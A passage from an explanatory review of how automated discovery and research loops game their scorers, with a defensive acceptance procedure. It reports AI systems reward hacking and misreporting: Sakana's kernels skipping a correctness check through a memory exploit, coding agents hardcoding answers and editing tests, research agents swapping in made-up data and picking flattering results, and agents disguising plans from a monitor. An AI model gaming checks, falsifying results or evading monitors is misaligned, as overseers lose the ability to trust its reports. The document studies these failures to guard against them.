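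The rubrics also improved. With GPT-4o on HealthBench, DecoEvo's rubrics covered 51.4% of the official criteria, compared with 37.8% for the fixed principles and 32.1% for the version that selected by the solver's score. A larger share of DecoEvo's criteria also matched official ones, so the higher coverage did not come simply from longer lists. Its rubrics still missed almost half of the official criteria.

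*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a related method that trains the rubric writer's weights. The writer earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead a small frozen judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. The pairs come from the solver's outputs, with no human labels. Here too, the rubric writer's reward does not depend on the solver's score, so it is not rewarded for raising that score with lenient criteria.

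DecoEvo's main weakness is that the same model writes the answers, the rubrics and the audits. The discrimination audit uses the auditor's preference in place of a true answer. If the model tends to rate confident false statements above cautious true ones, the solver may produce the false statements, the auditor may prefer them, and the revised rubric may then reward them. Scores under the official rubrics still rose on these benchmarks, so such errors did not cancel the gains there, but a project without labels would have no official rubric to reveal them.

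### Verify by Doing: inspecting results instead of labelling them

A scorer can also look for evidence that a task is complete. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that adapts a solver and an evaluator while they work on a single task. The evaluator uses tools to inspect files and the state of the software. In a budget task, for example, its first checks looked only at labels and headers, but an updated version read the cells and recalculated the totals.

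To decide whether to adopt a new evaluator, a fixed reviewer compares the new evaluator's report with the current evaluator's report on the same candidates. The reviewer looks for evidence and counterexamples, not for high scores. It sees the reports in both orders, because language models can favour whichever comes first, and the new evaluator must win both times. A new solver must produce a fresh output that wins its own comparisons, so it gets no credit if the evaluator selects an earlier output.

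The table shows the percentage of tasks the final output solved, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. HGM is a method that searches for better solvers.

| Method | Office workflows (AutomationBench) | Banking service (τ³ Banking) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| HGM without true scores | 31.8 | 41.2 |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator fixed | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 |
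| HGM with true scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as the results vary between runs. Inspection with tools added slightly more, and without it the full method's scores fell to 34.3 and 46.0.

The two rows for HGM give a rough idea of how much true scores help, raising the results of the same kind of search by about 11 and 15 points. The comparison favors true scores, because the search could use them to pick a successful attempt on the same task used to measure the results. Verify by Doing achieved around half of that gain without true scores.

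### Combining 42 scorers by agreement

A project can also spread the risk by using many scorers at once. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) did this in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for N yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each on three variables. Solutions are easy to check, but it is hard to predict which solver programs will cope with large problems, because tests on large problems take a lot of computation and a solver that is fast with 100 variables may scale badly beyond 1,000.

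The search began with a scorer written by an expert. It fits curves to a solver's step counts on the problem sizes tested so far and extrapolates to N = 2,000. A language model added new scorers during the search, and the final collection contained 42. Each scorer ranks all the solvers, and scorer i gets a weight proportional to

max(τ̃ᵢ, 0) · 0.9^(aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the scorer's age in rounds and τ̃ᵢ is the median of its Kendall correlations with the other scorers. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so τ = 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs. The weights add up to 1. A solver's consensus score is the weighted average of its ranks, scaled so that 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. A separate model, the meta-agent, periodically reviews the scorers and can raise or lower their weights.

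The expert's scorer has a weakness that the consensus reduced. The scorer ranked one solver second because the solver's results up to N = 320 fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly, although nobody had tested it on anything larger. It ranked another solver only sixth, even though that solver had already succeeded at N = 1,810. The consensus ranked the first solver 172nd.

To test how much the consensus helped, the researchers ran the search from the same starting solver with different scorers. They measured each run by its reach, the largest N at which a solver finished more than half of 100 test problems within the allowed number of steps. The starting solver had a reach of 453.

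| Scorer used in the search | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Fixed expert scorer, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Fixed expert scorer, run 2 | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Fixed solve rate at N = 320 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Fixed scorer written by a model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Fixed average-log scorer, run 1 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
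| Fixed average-log scorer, run 2 | 453 | 453 | 57 |

The fixed expert scorer produced the best result in one run and stalled at 640 in the other. Its first run also found the fastest solver in the study. On new problems with N = 1,810, that solver needed a median of 68,000 steps, while the two leading solvers from the original consensus search needed 113,000 and 125,000. A tuned version of the starting solver needed about 3.1 million.

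The consensus may make results more consistent, but one run of the full method can't show that, because two runs with the same expert scorer differed by a factor of four in reach. The original consensus search reached 1,810, but it isn't a comparable second run because it combined work from several separate searches. The last four rows are also weak evidence against fixed scorers in general, because the researchers chose those scorers to expose known problems. A builder with a reasonable expert scorer could run the search with it several times and compare the winners on large problems.

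### When scorers share an error

Weighting scorers by agreement assumes that the majority is right. Suppose five scorers are the same age. Three share a flaw and correlate with each other at 0.9, two are sound and correlate with each other at 0.8, and every correlation between the two groups is 0.1.

| Scorer | Correlations with the other four | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three flawed ones | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
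| Each of the two sound ones | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.059 |

The flawed scorers together get 1.5/1.7, or about 88%, of the weight, compared with 60% if all five scorers had equal votes. This can change which candidate wins. Suppose the flawed scorers rank an exploit first and the sound ones rank it last. Its consensus score is then 0.12, where lower is better. An honest candidate that the sound scorers rank first and the flawed ones rank a fifth of the way down the list scores 0.18, so the exploit wins. With equal votes, the honest candidate would win by 0.12 to 0.40.

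If one of the flawed scorers were sound instead, the same formula would give the three sound ones about 87% of the weight. So the outcome depends on which kind of scorer the language model writes more often. Age decay corrects a flawed majority only slowly. If the three flawed scorers were ten rounds older than the sound ones, they would still have 72% of the weight.

The real collection was similarly lopsided. A group of 23 scorers, connected by correlations of at least 0.7, made up 55% of the collection but had 74% of the weight. The meta-agent's adjustments raised the group's share of the weight to 90%. The group may still have been right, and the later scorers increasingly rewarded demonstrated success on large problems, which was the goal. But the meta-agent is not an independent check, because it runs on GPT-5.2, the same model that writes the scorers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge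 that agreement can reinforce a single model's biases.

One family of scorers shared an error. They accounted for failed attempts by adding u/(1 − u) times the step budget to a solver's step count, where u was the recorded share of unsolved problems. But the test software stopped each batch as soon as more than half of the problems were solved, so a successful solver usually had a recorded u of 0.49, however reliable it was. With a budget of 100,000 steps, the formula then adds about 96,000. A solver that needs 10,000 steps gets a score of about 106,000, and one that needs 5,000 gets about 101,000, so doubling the speed barely changes the score.

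Scorers that use the same test results share the limits of those results. All the test problems in the search were "planted", meaning that the software chose a solution first and built the problem around it, so none of the 42 scorers could have measured how solvers perform on unplanted problems. On hard unplanted problems, the leading consensus solver needed a median of about 124,000 steps at N = 640, while the tuned starting solver needed 71,000. On easier unplanted problems, the consensus solver was faster.

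The simple model with normal errors shows why adding scorers helps so little when they share errors. If K scorers each have an error spread of s, and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, their average has an error variance of s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). The noisier scorer in the earlier example had an error spread of 2, and its winner among 1,000 candidates was worth 1.45. Averaging 20 such scorers with independent errors would raise this to 2.96. If their errors correlated at 0.5, the winner would be worth only 1.84, and adding more scorers could never raise it above 1.87.

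Using models from different developers may lower the correlation, but the panel of four evaluators in the mathematics experiment still accepted the same bad arguments. A project can also give each group of closely correlated scorers a single vote. In the example with five scorers, the two groups would then have equal weight, and the exploit would score 0.5 against 0.1 for the honest candidate. Equal votes for groups can also give a badly designed scorer too much influence, so a project with only a few trusted checks should use some of them on candidates that one group ranks near the top and another near the bottom. At least one group must be wrong about each of these candidates, and a single trusted answer can help show which.

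## Checking the winning result before it is reported

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a discovery loop that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). The loop translates operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels and then evolves them for speed. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The company knew that the loop could cheat because it had already thrown out some early results in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

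Robert Tjarko Lange and other Sakana researchers published the best kernels with their report, along with a dataset of all the kernels the system had found. This let outsiders test the claims, and users on X soon did. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code and said the company should have been suspicious when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results". According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory to avoid the correctness check.

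Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how such an exploit can work. KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used, compares each kernel's output with the output of the original PyTorch code. Some kernels do nothing, but they still pass this comparison if the evaluation code reads memory that contains the correct answer left over from the PyTorch run. They also run very fast because they do no work. The lab also found models that wrote a real kernel but never called it.

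Within days Sakana confirmed, in a statement quoted by Halfacree, that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, said it had made its evaluation code more robust, and promised a revised paper. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha later put the corrected speedups at around 10% to 100%. A kernel that Sakana had advertised as 100 times as fast might therefore be at most twice as fast.

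The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes examples of kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter benchmark, *robust-kbench*, which tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and with varied inputs.

### Why the winner needs a stricter check

Exploits can be rare among all candidates and still be common among winners. Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates, and ten of them are exploits that outscore all the rest. The winner will then be an exploit, even though only 1% of the candidates are.

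When a reviewer rejects a winning exploit, the next exploit takes its place, so the reviewer has to catch all ten. If the reviewer catches 90% of exploits and the mistakes are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an exploit wins in 65% of searches. This happens even though only about one in 1,000 of the candidates that pass such a review would be an exploit. To reduce the 65% to 5%, the reviewer could miss only about one exploit in 200.

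*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review that goes down the ranking. To compare its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000, it starts with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel turns out to game the benchmark or only call PyTorch, the review moves on to the next fastest, until a kernel passes or none are left. This is much better than trusting the top score, but each additional kernel reviewed is another chance for an exploit to get through, so a builder should count the rejections. Several in a row suggest that the scorer has a flaw that the loop is exploiting, and fixing it makes more sense than going further down the list.

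A strict check is practical for the winner because there is only one. An expert could not realistically spend an hour on each of 1,000 candidates, but an hour on the winner is a small part of the cost of most searches.

### Invented data and selected results

When a discovery system writes scientific papers, the winning result is a claim about an experiment, and the score may depend on choices left out of the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for four such problems in two open-source systems: The AI Scientist v2, the successor to the system that tried to extend its own time limit, and Agent Laboratory, which takes a research idea through to a written report.

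The researchers invented a task so that no model could know the answers from its training data. A hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and the systems had to develop a method that predicts which ones it accepts. The table shows the test for each problem and the result.

| Problem | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking easy benchmarks | Choose 4 of 20 datasets after seeing the best previous score on each | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of selections | 47.1% of choices came from the easiest of five levels, against 18.0% without the previous scores |
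| Leaking test data | Make 20% or 30% of test labels wrong, so honest accuracy should be at most 80% or 70% | 1 of 20 runs above the limit, by one point | 5 of 20 runs above the limit, four of them at 97% to 100% |
| Picking a flattering metric | Offer two equally valid metrics, one of which makes the results look worse | Choice depended on which metric came first in the prompt | Reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs |
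| Choosing results afterwards | Reverse the test scores of five finished projects, so that the best in training looks worst in the test | Chose the best in training 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5% | Chose it 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0% |

The impossible accuracies came from runs in which the systems had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data. Neither system trained on the test data. In one of Agent Laboratory's runs, the logged reason for the replacement was faster training and prototyping. Replacing the data may be acceptable for a first trial, but the final paper did not mention it. Some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out, so a reader would take the numbers in these papers for results on the real benchmark.

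The last row matters most for discovery loops. In both systems, the AI judge that decides which experiment to continue or report can see the test scores. When the researchers reversed those scores, The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the project with the worst training and validation results to picking it 49% of the time. Because the test score influences selection, the reported score will tend to be too high even if every experiment is sound.

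Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these problems. For each one, the auditor examined 100 projects with the problem and 100 without it. Its accuracy was 51.4%, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74.0% when it also had the logs and code.

| Problem | Caught, paper alone (%) | Caught, with logs and code (%) | False alarms, paper alone (%) | False alarms, with logs and code (%) |
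|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking easy benchmarks | 67 | 87 | 52 | 42 |
| Leaking test data | 47 | 83 | 56 | 22 |
| Picking a flattering metric | 42 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| Choosing results afterwards | 32 | 67 | 25 | 27 |
| All four | 47.0 | 78.3 | 44.3 | 30.0 |

The detection rate for leaked data may be inflated because real leaks could be harder to spot than the ones tested. Neither system had leaked any data, so the researchers inserted leaks by hand and edited the logs to match. Newer models would probably do better overall, but no model can detect a discarded experiment from a paper that omits it.

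Even with logs and code, most of this auditor's flags would be wrong in ordinary use. If one project in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 projects the auditor would flag 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. It could select projects for a person to read, but it should not reject any on its own. The auditor also needs logs that the agent cannot write, because the Darwin Gödel Machine produced false test logs.

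### Error rates of hidden tests, AI judges and edit detection

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways of detecting cheating by coding agents. They gave the agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. To detect cheating, they kept up to ten tests per problem hidden, had AI judges read the final code, and recorded any edits to the test files. People then reviewed the solutions that any of these methods flagged.

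In 14 cases, a solution passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Half of these were cheating, such as code that contained the expected answers. Three more used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Some bad solutions also passed every test, including three of Claude Code's shortcuts, because the problem's test cases covered too few situations. A hidden test drawn from the same collection as the visible ones has the same gaps.

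Edit detection flagged six runs on the ordinary problems, all by Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after passing it, probably because it had been trained to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the script. All six solutions were correct. An edited or deleted test script is a good reason to rerun the original tests, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

The AI judges did best. The table shows their errors on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were cheating.

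| Judge | Cheating missed | Honest solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 2 |

GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the cheating and flagged 1% of the honest solutions. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case, which GPT-5 had no access to. The true miss rate could be higher, because people did not read every solution that all the methods had passed as honest. Gabor and colleagues also cite results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On longer and more complex tasks, METR found the same miss rate for GPT-5 and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

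A judge that misses 16.7% of exploits is accurate enough to estimate how often agents cheat, but not to approve a winner. In the earlier example with ten exploits, at least one would get past the judge in 84% of searches if the judge's misses were independent. If all ten exploits were copies of the same trick, the judge would probably catch all or none of them, and the figure would be closer to 17%.

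The quality of the tests also affects how often systems cheat, because a scorer that rejects correct candidates leaves cheating as one of the few ways to pass. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on 44% of these problems and on 0.7% of the others. Claude Code did so on 33% and 2.1%, respectively.

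Results from Vesper, the loop whose second agent reads each candidate's code, show how exploits take the top places in a ranking. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Vesper was run on the problem with 26 circles, where the radii in the best valid packings sum to about 2.636. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the solver, the reviewing agent flagged 7.8% of candidates, or 16.6% when the solver could look up earlier attempts. Without the reviewing agent, the highest score was above 10 billion.

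The researchers did not compare the reviewing agent's verdicts with human ones, so its error rates are unknown. It flagged none of the roughly 376 candidates written by a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which suggests that it seldom raises false alarms, at least on that model's code. It is harder to guess how many exploits the agent misses, because it also runs on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

A score ceiling, a much simpler check, did equally well on this problem. When the researchers discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a reviewing agent, the best remaining packing had the same sum, 2.63599, as the best one from the runs with a reviewer. Each setting had only two runs, and a ceiling of 3 can't catch an exploit that scores 2.64. But a ceiling uses none of the search budget, while reviewing uses part of it. With the weaker model, which produced no detected exploits, the best score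 was slightly lower with the reviewer than without it.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and a separate evaluator scored every method on three to five benchmarks.

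Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. The system then froze the paper, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the score. One monitor checked the code for forbidden training data, and another rejected the method if the code differed from the paper in any important way.

After the runs, a monitor read the record of the work on all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious case in full. The researchers excluded 39 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Some of these involved more than one kind:

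- In 26 cases, an agent submitted an unchanged method again in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In 10 cases, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8 cases, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan.

Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its type of behaviour, and none won. Repeating runs is the easiest kind of cheating to underestimate, because each run is a genuine measurement. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points above the method's true level. Reporting the average of all runs fixes this.

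The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitors caught. Nobody planted known cases of cheating to see how many the monitors would miss. The monitors and the agents were all Claude models, so they may have the same blind spots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The researchers also accounted for selection effects that arise without any cheating. The winner for each kind of behaviour was the best of about 150 methods, which they write biases its score upwards. They therefore used two further tests. The first, a benchmark the agents never saw, helped them choose among the leading methods. The second, an audit in which an AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, played no part in any choice. The winning methods did better than the untrained models on almost every comparison in the audit, which is much stronger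 evidence than the scores the agents had optimized.

### A line of agents that cheated less

In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that their self-improving system, AIDE², cheated less over successive generations, although such a system could be expected to cheat more. AIDE² rewrites the code of an AI research agent, tests each new version on research tasks and keeps a version only if it beats the best one so far. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

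The researchers then had the starting agent and two later versions write GPU kernels, a task that the loop had not used. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program, and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

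| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85, the last one accepted | 32% |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% |

The drop from 55% to 32% amounts to nine combinations, from 21 to 12. If the combinations were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in 20. Version 85 and the human-developed agent differ by only three combinations, which is too few to rank them.

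The definition also counts kernels that are fast alone but slow inside a larger program for ordinary technical reasons, without exploiting a flaw in the test. An agent that never made a kernel faster would have a rate of zero. So the result shows that the measured speedups of later versions' kernels more often carried over to real use, which is what a user cares about, but it doesn't show that those versions were less likely to exploit flaws in the test.

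A possible explanation is that each agent in AIDE² optimizes a visible score on its tasks, but the loop selects agents by how well their solutions do on hidden data. About a quarter of the rewrites that the loop tested and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so a loop that selected on those scores would have accepted them. However, Srikanth and colleagues did not run such a loop for comparison, and they write that they cannot tell which rewrites lowered the rate. Version 85's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will determine the final score, and this alone might have made a difference.

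Evidence from other studies on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. In Vesper, only the stronger model produced detected exploits, while in *EvilGenie* the rate of cheating fell from older to newer Claude reasoning models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several more comparisons and finds no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, although the methods have become more sophisticated. A new model therefore still needs the final check, even if an earlier version behaved well.

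### An acceptance procedure

The cases in this section suggest five steps for a result that people will publish or act on. Each step catches something the others can miss.

1. Before the search, write down the metric and the rule for reporting it, and store both where the loop cannot edit them. The rule should say how many runs count, how to combine them, and what to report if the winner fails a later step. For the circles, it could be: "We will report the sum of radii of the highest-scoring packing that passes an exact check, and the number of packings that failed it." With such a rule, nobody can switch to a more flattering metric or dataset afterwards without readers noticing.

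2. Test the winner on fresh cases. People should create or collect them after the search ends, and some should come from the setting in which people will use the result, like the training programs in the AIDE² study. Compare the new score with the old one, and expect some decline. In the simple numerical model with the original scorer, the winner scores 3.62 on average, and a second, independent measurement of it averages 2.90. About 95% of the time, the second score would be within 1.3 of this, so a score below 1.6 would suggest an exploit or another error in the scorer, beyond ordinary luck. If the winner fails and the search resumes, the cases are no longer fresh, and the next winner needs new ones.

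3. Have someone with no stake in the score rerun the result from clean code. This person starts with only the source code on a new machine, without saved outputs or files from the search, and measures the baseline as well as the winner. Sakana's kernels would probably have failed such a rerun, since outsiders found the problems soon after publication. The same person should read the winner's code, because a kernel that only calls PyTorch gives correct answers on every test. For a claimed discovery, it is also worth searching for earlier versions of the result. Rogero cites an analysis by the software company Cursor in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of a model's successful bug fixes on one benchmark had retrieved a known solution.

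4. Publish every version of the scorer, with the date of each change, the reason for it and who approved it. Include the number of candidates tried, any winners that failed the checks, and the logs and code of the search. This applies to helpful changes too. Version 85 of AIDE² added a patch to a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues regard this as a repair, and it seems to be one. But it was a change to a scorer by the agent whose work it scored, and readers need to know about it in order to judge the score.

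5. Rescore the winner under the first version of the scorer, and rescore the starting candidate under the last. In the following invented example, a report that gave only the first and last scores would claim a gain of 30 points.

| Candidate | First scorer | Last scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting candidate | 60 | 75 |
| Winner | 62 | 90 |

The starting candidate gains 15 points from the change of scorer alone. The winner beats the starting candidate by 15 points under the last scorer but by only 2 under the first. The report should include both candidates' scores under both scorers. A small gain under the first scorer does not prove that the loop weakened the scorer, because the first version may have been wrong. In the HASE experiment, the first circle scorer gave 35.46 to an impossible packing, far more than the valid winner could get. When the two scorers disagree this much, a trusted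 check is needed to determine which is closer to the goal. Without one, the claim should be limited to the gain found under both versions, which is 2 points in the example.
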